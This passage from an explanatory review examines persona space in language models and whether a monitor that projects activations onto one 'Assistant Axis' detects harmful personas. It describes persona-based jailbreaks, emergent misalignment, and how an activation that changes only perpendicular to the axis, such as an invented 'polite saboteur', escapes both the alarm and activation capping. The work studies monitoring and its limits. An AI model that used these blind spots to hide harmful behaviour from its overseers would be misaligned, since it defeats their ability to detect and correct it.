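The same list of variances supports several answers about the number of dimensions:

- Two components stand well above the rest.
- Reaching 70% of the variance takes at least four, because the third component holds less than 10%.
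- The participation ratio is 5.2.
- Reaching 90% of the variance takes 21 components.

As in the earlier table of variances, the participation ratio is low because it gives little weight to the later components, which here hold 41% of the variance. The space is two-dimensional by the participation ratio but 21-dimensional if the count has to cover 90% of the variance.

All of this comes from one fairly small model, and Geng and colleagues did not test whether the model uses these directions when it writes. The directions also seem to describe how a character talks more than how it acts. The researchers took 256 characters they had not used to build the map, ran their quotations through the model, and compared the resulting profiles with the human ratings. The correlation across all the traits had a median of 0.33 and was positive for 95% of the characters. Several of the failures were characters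 who talk differently from how they act. Aladdin's clever lines made him look studious and disciplined, but the volunteers had rated him a spontaneous goof-off.

### When an average cosine near zero hides a shared axis

A low average cosine between trait vectors does not show that the traits vary independently, because positive and negative cosines cancel. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated vectors for the Big Five personality traits in four chat models, using 200 pairs of contrasting examples for each trait. The average cosine between traits was 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 in Gemma 3 27B. The paper describes the traits as weakly correlated on average, which is accurate but can hide stronger correlations between particular traits.

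The average cosine between trait vectors can make the traits look independent even when they all vary along one dimension. If 100 trait vectors lie on a single line, with half pointing each way, pairs that point the same way have a cosine of 1 and pairs that point in opposite ways have a cosine of −1. The average over all pairs is about −0.01.

Among the Big Five trait vectors in Llama, the cosine between openness and extraversion was 0.47, and the cosine between extraversion and neuroticism was −0.39. The neuroticism vector tended to point away from the other four. Psychologists could just as well name that trait after its other end, emotional stability, which would reverse its vector and the sign of four of the ten cosines without changing anything in the model.

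The table below applies this change to the cosines that Li and colleagues report. The last column uses the fact that, for k vectors of equal length with an average cosine of c, some direction holds at least (1 + (k − 1)c)/k of their total squared length. For five perpendicular vectors, this is 20%.

| Model | Average cosine as reported | Average cosine with neuroticism reversed | Minimum share held by one direction |
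|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.30 | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.08 | 0.24 | 39% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.38 | 50% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.15 | 0.47 | 58% |

In the larger Qwen model, the reported average cosine was only 0.15, but a single direction must account for at least 58% of the five vectors. The smaller Qwen model has the higher average cosine as reported, but the larger one does when neuroticism is reversed. These figures are averages over many layers, so the share that a single direction accounts for could be lower at a particular layer.

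The arrangement of the five traits is similar in all four models. Li and colleagues compared the ten cosines from each model with those from every other model and found correlations between 0.90 and 0.99. The traits spread apart more with depth in Llama, where the average cosine falls by 0.11 from the early layers to the late ones, than in Gemma, where it falls by 0.02.

The map by Geng and colleagues is a larger example of the same cancellation. The average cosine between their 385 trait vectors was 0.003, even though the first component accounted for 37% of the variance. The order of a scale's two ends is arbitrary, so about as many vectors point one way along a component as the other.

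Squaring the cosines before averaging them keeps positive and negative values from canceling out. If the vectors have equal lengths and a mean near zero, the participation ratio is one divided by the average squared cosine. Geng and colleagues' ratio of 5.2 therefore implies an average squared cosine of about 0.19, or a typical cosine of about 0.44, positive or negative. Random vectors in the same space would typically have a cosine of 0.017. So the traits are strongly related, which can't be seen from the signed average.

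Li and colleagues also found that the same persona can have quite different activations depending on how researchers produce it. In Llama 3.1 8B, they produced each of three single-trait personas, such as a highly agreeable one, with a system prompt, with a prompt plus example dialogues, and by steering, which adds the trait vector to the model's activations. The two kinds of prompt gave similar activations, with average cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.92. The average between prompted and steered versions of the same persona was only about 0.5.

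The researchers' main text gives a much lower range for this comparison, 0.11 to 0.20. These are the lowest values at any layer, from layers 21 to 23. Even 0.5 is low, because the researchers compared whole activations, which usually have a great deal in common. Activations from a neutral persona prompt, for example, had a cosine of 0.98 with those from no persona at all. Steering also moved the activations three to five times as far from the baseline as prompting did, so some of the difference may come from the strength of the intervention. Even so, a map of prompted roles may be a poor guide to a steered model's activations.

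### Counting the directions within one persona

The maps so far count the directions along which characters differ from one another. Malik and ElSherief instead counted the directions that reveal whether a model has received a particular persona instruction. They gave the model 350 maths problems, with and without the instruction, and averaged the activations for each prompt. A linear classifier found the direction w that best separated the two sets. They then removed the part of every activation that lay along w, using the projection

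P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²

where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. After that, they trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated these steps until the classifier could do no better than guess.

At layer 20, this took 18 to 23 directions per persona in Llama 3 8B and 26 to 36 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Even the instruction to use emoji took 22 directions in Llama, more than Lu and colleagues needed to explain 70% of the variance among 275 roles.

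The two results are compatible because principal component analysis discards directions with little variance, whereas a classifier can use a very small difference as long as it is consistent. The activations also came from prompts that contained the persona instruction, so some of the directions may encode the instruction's wording.

The later directions also affect behaviour, though less than the first one. Llama's answers to everyday requests contained 9.5 emoji on average when the researchers controlled them with only the first emoji direction, and 13.5 when they used all the directions. For the refusal persona, the researchers suppressed the directions cumulatively and recorded when the model first complied with a harmful request. Suppressing a few was often enough for requests about fraud or hacking, but requests about physical harm or harassment took more. A method that counts only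 the first few directions can therefore leave out some that determine whether the model complies.

Even this higher count may be too low. After Malik and ElSherief removed every direction in Llama that a linear classifier could use, two kinds of nonlinear classifier still detected the persona in 63% to 79% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the information about a persona therefore does not lie along any single direction, so counting directions will miss it.

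### From a handful of dimensions to a thousand

Beckmann and Butlin read Lu and colleagues' results as evidence that persona space is low-dimensional and that the Assistant Axis, which they mostly equate with PC1, is its main feature. They argue that the small number of components puts persona space at a useful point between a single dimension, which couldn't capture all the meaningful differences among personas, and as many dimensions as the residual stream, which would leave hardly any structure. They call the evidence promising but limited because it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models.

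They also distinguish a role, which can be a shallow performance by the Assistant, from a persona, which is a stable set of dispositions. They cite research in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that has taken on Voldemort's character more deeply does not. If they are right, a map of prompted roles may mostly describe performances, which complicates their own interpretation. How many dimensions the deeper personas vary along would then be a separate question, better studied with fine-tuned models.

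Africa and Irving (2026), in *Thousand-dimensional structure*, an essay for the research organisation Resolution, suggest a much larger number. They reason that a model learns which behaviours go together because this helps it predict text. Someone who writes malicious code, for instance, may well be malicious in other ways. Africa and Irving reject the idea that all such links come down to one dimension from good to evil, in people or in models. If they did, developers would only have to set a model's position on that dimension correctly. They hope instead that about 1,000 dimensions can describe how behaviours are linked, far fewer than the trillions of parameters in a large model.

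The figure of 1,000 is a hope about what research might find, and nobody has measured it. The existing maps could not have detected that many dimensions, because an analysis of n vectors has at most n − 1 components after the mean is subtracted. Llama's 377 role vectors could therefore show no more than 376 dimensions, however complicated its characters were. The essay is also about links between behaviours throughout training, whereas the maps show average activations in a finished model. Nineteen components could account for 70% of the variance among roles even if hundreds of smaller ones determined which behaviours appear together.

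Africa and Irving care about the number of dimensions because a developer who corrects a model along the known ones may push bad behaviour into unknown ones. A developer who monitors only the largest dimensions could also miss a change in a small one.

There is little evidence on whether the low dimensionality seen in small models holds in large ones, and the results are mixed. Among Lu and colleagues' three models, the largest needed the most components. But of the two Qwen3.5 models that Li and colleagues examined, the larger one had its five trait vectors more concentrated along a single direction once neuroticism was reversed. The second comparison is cleaner because both models come from the same family, but it covers only five traits.

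Nobody seems to have repeated the 275-role map on a much larger model, on a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only some of its parts) or on a model that reasons at length before answering. The study mentioned earlier of a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model used only five steering vectors. For reasoning models, Africa and Irving think the persona in the reasoning may differ from the one in the answer, and Lu and colleagues' map covers only answers.

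## What a single projection can and cannot register

A one-axis monitor uses only one dimension of persona space, however many there are. It projects an activation onto a direction such as the Assistant Axis and raises an alarm when the resulting score crosses a threshold. The score changes only if the activation changes along that direction. Whether harmful characters produce such changes is an empirical question, and two rival hypotheses about it fit most of the findings from maps of prompted roles.

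### Splitting an activation in two

Scale the axis to length 1 and call it v. Any activation h is then the sum of a part along the axis and a perpendicular remainder r:

h = (h · v)v + r, where r · v = 0

Adding a vector u that is perpendicular to v changes the remainder but not the projection score, h · v:

(h + u) · v = h · v + u · v = h · v

In a residual stream of 5,000 numbers, u can lie anywhere in a space of 4,999 dimensions and can have any length.

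In an invented three-dimensional example, a monitor projects each persona onto the axis (1, 0, 0), so the score is just the first coordinate. The second coordinate runs from cruelty to kindness. The third measures readiness to give harmful help while keeping the manner of an assistant, a trait of the character called the polite saboteur.

| Invented character | Activation | Score | Remainder | Alarm below 2 |
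|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | (0, 0, 0) | No |
| Kind character | (1, 3, 0) | 1 | (0, 3, 0) | Yes |
| Cruel character | (1, −3, 0) | 1 | (0, −3, 0) | Yes |
| Polite saboteur | (4, 0, 3) | 4 | (0, 0, 3) | No |

The kind and cruel characters trigger the alarm equally, and the saboteur doesn't trigger it. Moving the threshold does not help, because any threshold that flags the saboteur also flags the default Assistant, and any that flags the cruel character also flags the kind one. Plain distance from the Assistant is no better here, because the kind and cruel characters are both 4.2 units away, farther than the saboteur at 3 units.

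A monitor could use cosine similarity instead of the dot product. The cosine with the axis is 1 for the Assistant, 0.8 for the saboteur and 0.32 for both the kind and the cruel character. The saboteur now looks slightly unusual, but the cosine still doesn't separate the kind character from the cruel one, because it depends on the length of the remainder, not its direction.

The same geometry applies to activation capping, the method that Lu and colleagues use to limit drift. At each chosen layer they replace h with

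h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest score they allow. If the score is already above τ, nothing changes. Otherwise the formula raises the score to τ and leaves the remainder alone. With τ = 2, the kind character moves to (2, 3, 0), the cruel one to (2, −3, 0), and the saboteur stays put. Capping might still make the cruel character behave better, if later layers turn the second coordinate into cruel text only when the first coordinate is low.

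Changes in the remainder leave the score unaffected only at the layer where the monitor computes it. Later layers combine the coordinates nonlinearly, so a change in the remainder at one layer can alter the score at a later one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) shows that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent when researchers intervene on them. A monitor that computes scores at several layers might therefore catch the saboteur, though the geometry does not guarantee it.

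### Two readings of the same map

The departure-first reading is the hypothesis that a model must leave the default Assistant before it can take on a harmful character, and that other dimensions then determine which character appears. Lu and colleagues suggest something similar but weaker: deviation from the Assistant opens up the possibility of harmful traits, which doesn't rule out other ways for those traits to appear. The separate-route reading is the hypothesis that harmful character can appear with little or no movement along the Assistant Axis. In the example, the cruel character fits the departure-first reading, and the saboteur could exist only if the separate-route reading were true.

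The readings differ most in what they imply about the harmful cases a monitor misses. If departure comes before harm, harm at a normal score should be rare, and the monitor should miss it mainly for mundane reasons, such as a threshold set too low or a brief lapse averaged out over a long answer. If there is a separate route to harm, the monitor will miss a class of harmful characters, and adjusting the threshold will not catch them.

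If the departure-first reading is right, a monitor will flag many harmless characters, because kind and cruel characters depart from the Assistant in the same way. Only a measurement along another direction would then reduce these false alarms. The separate-route reading is compatible with many false alarms or few, because it concerns cases where the score stays normal.

A model's score on the Assistant Axis can fall with no change of character, which would cause some false alarms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) warns that its own direction, a difference of averages like the Assistant Axis, may also encode the content or style of the misaligned and aligned answers used to compute it. A default Assistant that writes a gothic story on request could therefore score lower because of its prose alone. The number of false alarms also depends on the threshold. Lu and colleagues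 put their cap near the default Assistant's average score, which is sensible for capping, but an alarm set at that level would flag something like half of the Assistant's own answers.

The two readings also differ over how much harmfulness varies among personas with the same score. At high scores, the departure-first reading predicts that nearly every persona is harmless, while the separate-route reading predicts that some are harmful. Both readings allow wide variation at low scores, so the difference in harmfulness between *angel* and *demon*, which lie at similar distances from the Assistant, doesn't favour either.

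Suppose a model has 1,000 conversations. In 100 of them the score falls below the threshold, and 20 of those turn harmful. If the score always drops before a conversation turns harmful, the monitor catches all 20 harmful conversations and raises 80 false alarms. If 10 more conversations turn harmful while their scores stay normal, it catches 20 of 30. The monitor flags the same 100 conversations in both cases, so a developer who reviews only those can't tell which case is true.

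The separate-route reading also does not settle how many routes there are. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) computed a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuning domains and found the directions nearly perpendicular, whereas earlier work on emergent misalignment had found cosine similarities above 0.8. If harm takes a different direction in each domain, adding one "harm axis" to the monitor would not be enough. But these directions are also differences between average activations, so they may be nearly perpendicular partly because the domains cover different subjects.

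### Why perpendicular components do not settle it

In Qwen 3 32B, Lu and colleagues' third role component runs from *caregiver*, *counselor* and *empath* to *hacker*, *spy*, *saboteur* and *smuggler*. Principal component analysis always makes its components perpendicular, so the fact that this one is perpendicular to PC1 doesn't show that a model can become a saboteur without leaving the Assistant. The analysis can even produce patterns that the data lack. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) cites studies in which data with no oscillations had oscillating components.

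Perpendicular axes also don't imply that a model can occupy every combination of positions on them. In the example, the default Assistant, the kind character and the cruel one have uncorrelated scores on the first two perpendicular axes, and a principal component analysis of only these three would return exactly those two directions. Yet the scores are dependent, because the second is zero whenever the first is high. The departure-first reading predicts this funnel shape. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves the general point with points spread evenly over a sphere. Any two perpendicular coordinates there are dependent, since a point near the top can't also be far out to the side.

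Even the angle between two directions depends on how one measures length. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compares a misalignment direction in a base model with its counterpart in the chat version. The cosine was about 0.80 (37 degrees) in the raw coordinates, but about 0.31 (72 degrees) after whitening, which rescales the space so that every direction has equal variance. The two directions therefore look closely related before whitening and mostly separate after it.

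Perpendicularity can still be useful. In a small numerical example, *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) found that bringing feature directions closer to perpendicular reduced the mismatch between the intended and actual results of changing one feature. Perpendicular directions may well be easier to control separately, but the example doesn't show whether a model uses them separately when nobody intervenes.

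### Variance explained is not behavioural importance

The directions that a one-axis monitor leaves out can matter even if they explain little variance, because a small difference in activations can have a large effect on a model's later layers, and a large difference can have almost none.

*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the directions along which the final layer's activations varied most had less influence on the model's predictions than random directions did. The researchers shifted the activations by the same distance along each direction and measured how much the next-token predictions changed, in nats. Eight random directions changed them by 0.56 nats on average, the eight directions with the most variance by 0.12, and eight directions chosen for their influence on the output by 6.0.

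*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a similar result for instruction-tuned models. The direction that promotes the token a model is about to produce was nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance, at angles of roughly 73 to 82 degrees even in the final layer. This is weaker evidence, because unrelated directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Both studies also measured variance across all kinds of text, not across personas, and steering along PC1 of the role map does affect behaviour. The results therefore undermine the inference that a direction with small variance has a small effect, but they don't show that the minor persona directions strongly affect behaviour.

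*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) gives a clearer example of a minor component that mattered, in a different kind of network. The network guides an agent to stop at a particular location. Its sixth principal component accounted for 4.1% of the variance, but when the researchers held that component fixed, performance on trials without a cue fell by 93%. The leading components were enough to track the agent's location, though a monitor that followed only those would have been poor at predicting whether the agent would succeed.

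An important feature can account for little of the variance in a network's activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two unrelated facts about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy fact was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, but the easy fact took up far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, separated entirely by the easy fact, and almost no trace of the hard fact, which appeared only in later components. Training the network on the hard fact first narrowed the gap, so the order of learning was partly responsible.

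A persona's manner may be easier to recognise than its honesty. A bard's manner shows in almost every sentence, whereas recognising a dishonest adviser may require comparing the advice with the facts and the user's interests. If manner is easier to recognise, it could dominate the role map even in a model whose behaviour depends just as much on honesty. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### If the Assistant is a region or a curve

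Lu and colleagues suspect that the Assistant is not a straight line in activation space. It might instead be a region, with ordinary answers scattered around a centre and other characters outside. In the invented example, suppose ordinary answers stay within 1 unit of (4, 0, 0). The saboteur is 3 units from that point, so it is outside the region, even though its projection onto the axis is the same as the centre's.

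This makes the phrase "leaving the Assistant" ambiguous. Even if models always left the region before causing harm, which would make the departure-first idea broadly correct, a one-axis monitor could still miss the saboteur. The dispute between the two readings is about movement along the axis, because that is what the monitor measures.

The Assistant's activations could also lie on a curved set. Suppose they stay at distance 4 from the origin but move along the second axis when the Assistant comforts someone. An answer at about (1.9, 3.5, 0) would still belong to the Assistant, but it would trigger the alarm.

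*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) provides some evidence that personas in general lie on a curved surface. Xu, Xu and Wu gave about 2,000 persona descriptions to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and estimated that the surface has roughly 15 to 23 dimensions. Professional characters formed dense clusters, and fictional ones were more isolated. The researchers then tested which measure of distance best matched behaviour. A good measure should place a persona closer to one that answers questions similarly than to one that answers very differently.

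| Distance measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line, rescaled by variance | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Along the curved surface | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Guessing would score 50%. The middle row is relevant to variance as well as curvature, because rescaling gives a step in a rarely used direction more weight than the same step in a common one. Rescaling alone improved the match by about 2 points. The gains are modest, and even the best measure failed on about a third of comparisons between clearly similar and clearly different personas. Because Xu and colleagues reduced each persona to one average activation, their surface describes how personas are arranged but cannot show whether the default Assistant itself fills a region or follows a curve.

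### Observations that would tell the readings apart

A fair test of the departure-first reading has to define departure without referring to harm. If "leaving the Assistant" just means behaving badly, the reading is true by definition. Researchers could instead measure how much the default Assistant's score varies across ordinary answers, and count a departure only when a score falls outside that range.

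Researchers would then look for harmful answers that score within the normal range. The most useful test characters sound like consultants and give calm, well-organised advice meant to hurt the user. Theatrical villains would not help, because both readings predict low scores for them. Repeatedly finding harmful answers with normal scores, at several layers and throughout each answer, would be strong evidence against the departure-first reading. Finding none would support that reading only if the test had included many of these consultant-like characters.

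Timing is a second kind of evidence. If moving away from the assistant persona makes harm possible, the score should fall before the harmful content begins. If the score fell only after the text had turned harmful, that would suggest the axis was measuring the style of the harmful answer.

The right interventions could settle more than a projection can. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a small set of directions in Qwen 2.5 14B that overlapped the assistant direction, with an average cosine of 0.565. Removing these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero. Removing only the part of them perpendicular to the assistant direction also cut it to zero.

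So something outside the assistant direction was necessary for the harm. This is consistent with a route to misalignment that doesn't require moving away from the Assistant persona. It is equally consistent with the possibility that the model must move away from that persona and also change along another dimension to become malicious. Nadaf also made an untouched model misaligned by adding the directions to its activations, but those directions still included their overlap with the assistant direction. The decisive experiment would add only the part perpendicular to the assistant direction, while holding the Assistant Axis score at its default value in every later layer. If the model became broadly and coherently misaligned under those conditions, that would establish a separate route in that model.

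## Steering and role-prompt experiments

Lu and colleagues steered models in both directions along the Assistant Axis to test whether this changes what they write, which mapping role vectors can't establish. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to adopt another persona, but which persona depended on the model. The researchers also tried limiting how far models could move along the axis and, in a separate test, gave models a role followed by a harmful request.

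### Pushing a model away from the Assistant

This experiment required roles that a model usually plays while still calling itself an AI. The researchers ranked roles by their similarity to each model's Assistant Axis and took the 50 with the highest average rank, including researcher, debugger and lawyer. They paired each role's four system prompts with five questions, for a total of 1,000 combinations. They asked the model who it was, what its name was, where it came from, whether it was a large language model and whether it was role-playing.

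Steering shifted the model's activations at a middle layer, at every token, by an amount scaled to their average length in ordinary chats. A second language model then judged whether the Assistant or another character had written each answer. It labeled characters human if they had a human name or some lived experience, nonhuman if they had an invented name like AccountBot and didn't mention being an AI, and mystical if they spoke in an esoteric way.

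| Model | Pushed away from the Assistant | Pushed to the extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | Mostly human characters | Human characters, then a mystical voice |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mostly nonhuman characters | A mystical, theatrical voice |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human and nonhuman characters about equally | A mystical, theatrical voice |

Without steering, Qwen gave its name as Qwen in the debugger role. Under moderate steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. Under stronger steering, it said it was C-17, a coder who prays to "the god of the code".

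Llama was the most likely of the three models to take on another persona, but it often did so without any steering. When prompted to act as a planner, it introduced itself as Ethan Thompson before steering and as Ka'zion, a name it said the cosmos had given it, after steering. In cases like this, the model had already left the Assistant persona, and steering replaced one character with a stranger one.

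The difference between Gemma and Qwen may be smaller than it looks, because the judge's nonhuman category is close to its Assistant category. Without steering, Gemma answered as "Judge LawBot, an AI", which counts as the Assistant. The same answer without "an AI" would have counted as a nonhuman character. Becoming a bot with a different name is arguably a smaller change than inventing a childhood in Alabama, as Qwen did when playing a mentor.

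### Why one push leads to different characters

In the notation of the previous section, where r is the part of an activation h perpendicular to the axis v, pushing the model away from the Assistant by an amount α gives

h − αv = (h · v − α)v + r

The push lowers the score but doesn't change r at that layer, so it makes the activation less like the Assistant's without determining which character replaces it. The role prompt and the model's training both shape r, and the later layers determine the output text. All of these differ between models, so it isn't surprising that the characters differ too.

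The exact steering direction also affects which kind of character appears. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen along PC1 instead of the closely related Assistant Axis, the model invented human experiences more often and spoke mystically less often.

The mystical voice is harder to explain, since it appeared in all three models and in the accountant and engineer roles. Anthropic suggests that it may be average role-playing taken to an extreme. This is somewhat plausible because one end of the axis is an average over hundreds of characters, and averaging would cancel much of what is peculiar to a pirate or a bartender but keep any theatricality they share. However, very strong steering also takes activations outside the range that the later layers handled in training. This could cause some of the strangeness, particularly as strong steering also degraded the models' output in another experiment.

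In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail what changes when a model plays a character. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. They compared Gemma 3 4B's default Assistant with four personas it role-played (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories it wrote.

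After filtering, Danilov and colleagues had 108 features at an early layer, 225 at a middle one and 196 at a later one. The role-played personas shared 30, 44 and 24 of these with the Assistant, while the story characters shared only 1, 7 and 4. So a model playing a dog keeps some of the Assistant's features. According to Danilov and colleagues, it adds an immersive state that stories also have, plus content specific to the persona. The number of features that introduce a concept, such as animals or teaching, rose from 2 at the early layer to 42 at the later one.

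The study treats the immersive state as a counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis. If this is right, the axis would mainly track how immersed the model is, and the features that make its persona a dog or a teacher would lie largely in other directions. The main findings also held in Llama 3.1 8B, but that is another small model. None of the four personas was malicious, so the study can't show whether cruelty enters a persona in the same way as a dog's interest in bones.

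The effect of steering can also depend on the persona the model is already playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used a different direction, trained to capture which tasks the default Assistant prefers. Steering along it while the model chose between two tasks raised the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.05 to 0.95, averaged over six personas. But on open-ended prompts, the same direction sometimes seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian, even though it was computed from the Assistant alone.

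### Pushing a model toward the Assistant

Lu and colleagues tested steering in the opposite direction on persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that tell a model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. They took 1,100 pairs of a system prompt and a question from an existing dataset covering 44 categories of harm. Without steering, these pairs produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. A language model judged the answers, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

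Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers. Refusals rose slightly in some models, but the models mostly still discussed the topic and shifted to something harmless. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, recommended boycotts instead of sabotage. Steering away from the Assistant made the jailbreaks slightly more successful, though their success rate had limited room to increase.

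These results fit the departure-first reading, in which a model must leave the Assistant before it can become harmful. Steering left the jailbreak prompt and the perpendicular part of the activation at the steered layer unchanged, yet much of the harm disappeared when the score went up. But transformer layers rescale their input to a standard size before using it, so adding a large vector along the axis makes the rest of the activation smaller after rescaling. The villain's other characteristics may have weakened for that reason, even if they don't normally depend on the score.

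Making the model's manner more Assistant-like also didn't always remove the harmful content. In one published example, Qwen plays the head of a trafficking ring and the user asks how it finds targets. The steered answer has the bland tone of hiring advice, but it still mentions identifying people who may be vulnerable, which closely resembles the behavior of the polite saboteur in the previous section.

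Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, with axes computed from their chat versions. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so they gave the models openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "People would say I am". They collected 400 completions per opening at each steering strength and used a language model to label them.

Pushing toward the Assistant produced more speakers in supportive and professional occupations, such as therapists and consultants, and far fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Other effects differed between the models. Gemma's speakers mentioned fewer extraverted and fewer neurotic traits, while Llama's mentioned fewer traits connected with openness, such as creativity.

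The contrast between practical help and spirituality therefore seems to exist before post-training, which may partly explain why chat models sound mystical when steered away from the Assistant. Compared with steering along the Assistant Axis, steering the base version of Gemma along PC1 produced a sharper rise in professional occupations, fewer speakers who worked in mental health, and slightly more conscientious than agreeable traits. The axis apparently includes some of the warmth of the caring professions that PC1 leaves out.

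### Harmful requests after a role prompt

Steering shows that the Assistant Axis affects behaviour, but a monitor only measures the projection of the model's activations onto the axis. Its usefulness therefore depends on how well that projection predicts harm without steering. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they gave the model one of 275 role prompts and one of 10 questions unrelated to the role, for 2,750 different openings. They averaged the activations over the model's first answer and projected the average onto the axis.

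They then continued each opening separately with each of 440 harmful questions from the jailbreak dataset, producing 1.21 million second turns. They scored each opening by the percentage of its 440 second answers that the judge labeled harmful. Because every opening was followed by the same questions, differences in question difficulty couldn't explain why some openings led to more harmful answers.

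The farther the first answer was from the Assistant, the more harm tended to follow, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. A linear prediction from that distance therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variance in harm. Sampling noise can explain little of the rest, because with 440 answers per opening, chance would typically change the harm rate by only about two percentage points.

Some of the unexplained variance may arise because the relationship isn't linear. Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while far from it the rate depended heavily on the role. A straight line fits this pattern poorly, so a curve would probably account for somewhat more of the variance. But a curve would still predict the same rate for two roles with the same score.

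*Angel* and *demon*, for example, have similar scores on the Assistant Axis, but *demon* led to harmful answers more often. This difference is unsurprising, since one of the angel prompts describes a celestial guardian of pure benevolence. A monitor that used only this axis would treat the two roles alike, as it did the invented kind and cruel characters in the previous section.

The departure-first reading predicts this pattern of little harm near the Assistant and harm that varies widely farther away. Anthropic suggests the pattern arises because a model that moves away from the Assistant also moves away from the safeguards its developers trained into that character.

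The experiment doesn't directly support the separate-route reading, in which a model can be harmful with little or no movement along the axis, but it wasn't designed to find such cases. A fair test requires characters who are harmful but resemble consultants, and the roles nearest the Assistant, such as analyst and reviewer, don't call for harming anyone. Results for *spy* and *saboteur*, which were on the list, would be more informative than those for *demon*, because spies and saboteurs need to seem trustworthy.

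The questions also favoured role-play. One asked which strategies "you employ" in ransomware attacks, which makes little sense unless the model is playing a criminal. A model playing an analyst has an easy reason to decline, while one playing a demon can answer in character. The character might matter much less when a user asks for harmful advice in neutral terms.

Cause and effect are also uncertain for two other reasons. First, the role prompt was still in the conversation during the harmful request, so it could have separately lowered the first score and increased the later harm. Second, the score was measured on the first answer and the harm on the second. A model that began near the Assistant could have moved away while answering the harmful question, so the few harmful answers that followed a high score don't prove that harm can occur without such a move. Testing that would require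 scoring the harmful answer itself.

### Capping the score

Constant steering affects every answer, including those that need no correction. Activation capping, which the previous section introduced, intervenes only when the score falls below a chosen level τ. If s is the score before capping, the formula comes down to

h ← max(s, τ)v + r

Capping does not change r, so the demon and angel personas still differ at that layer exactly as they did before, except possibly in their scores.

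To choose τ, Lu and colleagues looked at the scores of 912,000 answers. This matches the total number of their role, trait and default answers, so nearly two thirds came from the trait prompts. They tried caps at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and performance. They describe the 1st percentile as stricter, so they must have counted percentiles from the Assistant end.

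Capping a single layer had too little effect to be useful. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71). Capping one layer is likely too weak because the part of the activation perpendicular to the axis still carries information about the character, which later layers can use to recreate the departure from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

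With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, while the two models did about as well as before on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The researchers picked the settings by comparing many combinations of layers and caps, so the effect on new jailbreaks might be somewhat smaller. None of the four tests measured role-play or fiction, which capping seems most likely to damage because it applies to benevolent characters such as angels as much as to demons.

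Many answers were still harmful. If the original success rates of 65.3% to 88.5% fell by 60%, between 26% and 35% of answers would still be harmful, and if they fell by 50%, between 33% and 44% would be. Without a persona, the same questions produced harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

The remaining harmful answers matter for the dispute between the two readings because they show that a normal score across 8 or even 16 layers is not enough to make an answer harmless. Capping kept each token's score at or above τ at every capped layer. Since τ is close to the default Assistant's average, the model was about as Assistant-like as usual by that measure, and a monitor using only those layers would have detected nothing wrong.

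This result doesn't refute the departure-first reading, because it doesn't show that an uncapped model can produce harmful answers without first departing from the Assistant. Capping forced the scores up, and an uncapped model giving the same answers might have had low scores. The capping also started late, at layer 46 in Qwen, so earlier layers could still depart from the Assistant and pass on what they had computed. A monitor at a middle layer might still have detected that departure. The result suggests that much of the harm in these jailbreaks depends on the score at the capped layers, but that a considerable part can survive without a low score there.

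### Characters with different values

*Angel* and *demon* are only two characters, and both are extreme. In *When Personas Become Harmful*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026) studied personas with more ordinary convictions, based on the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's survey. The personas' harm rates varied widely between values, but the study's design affects what those rates mean.

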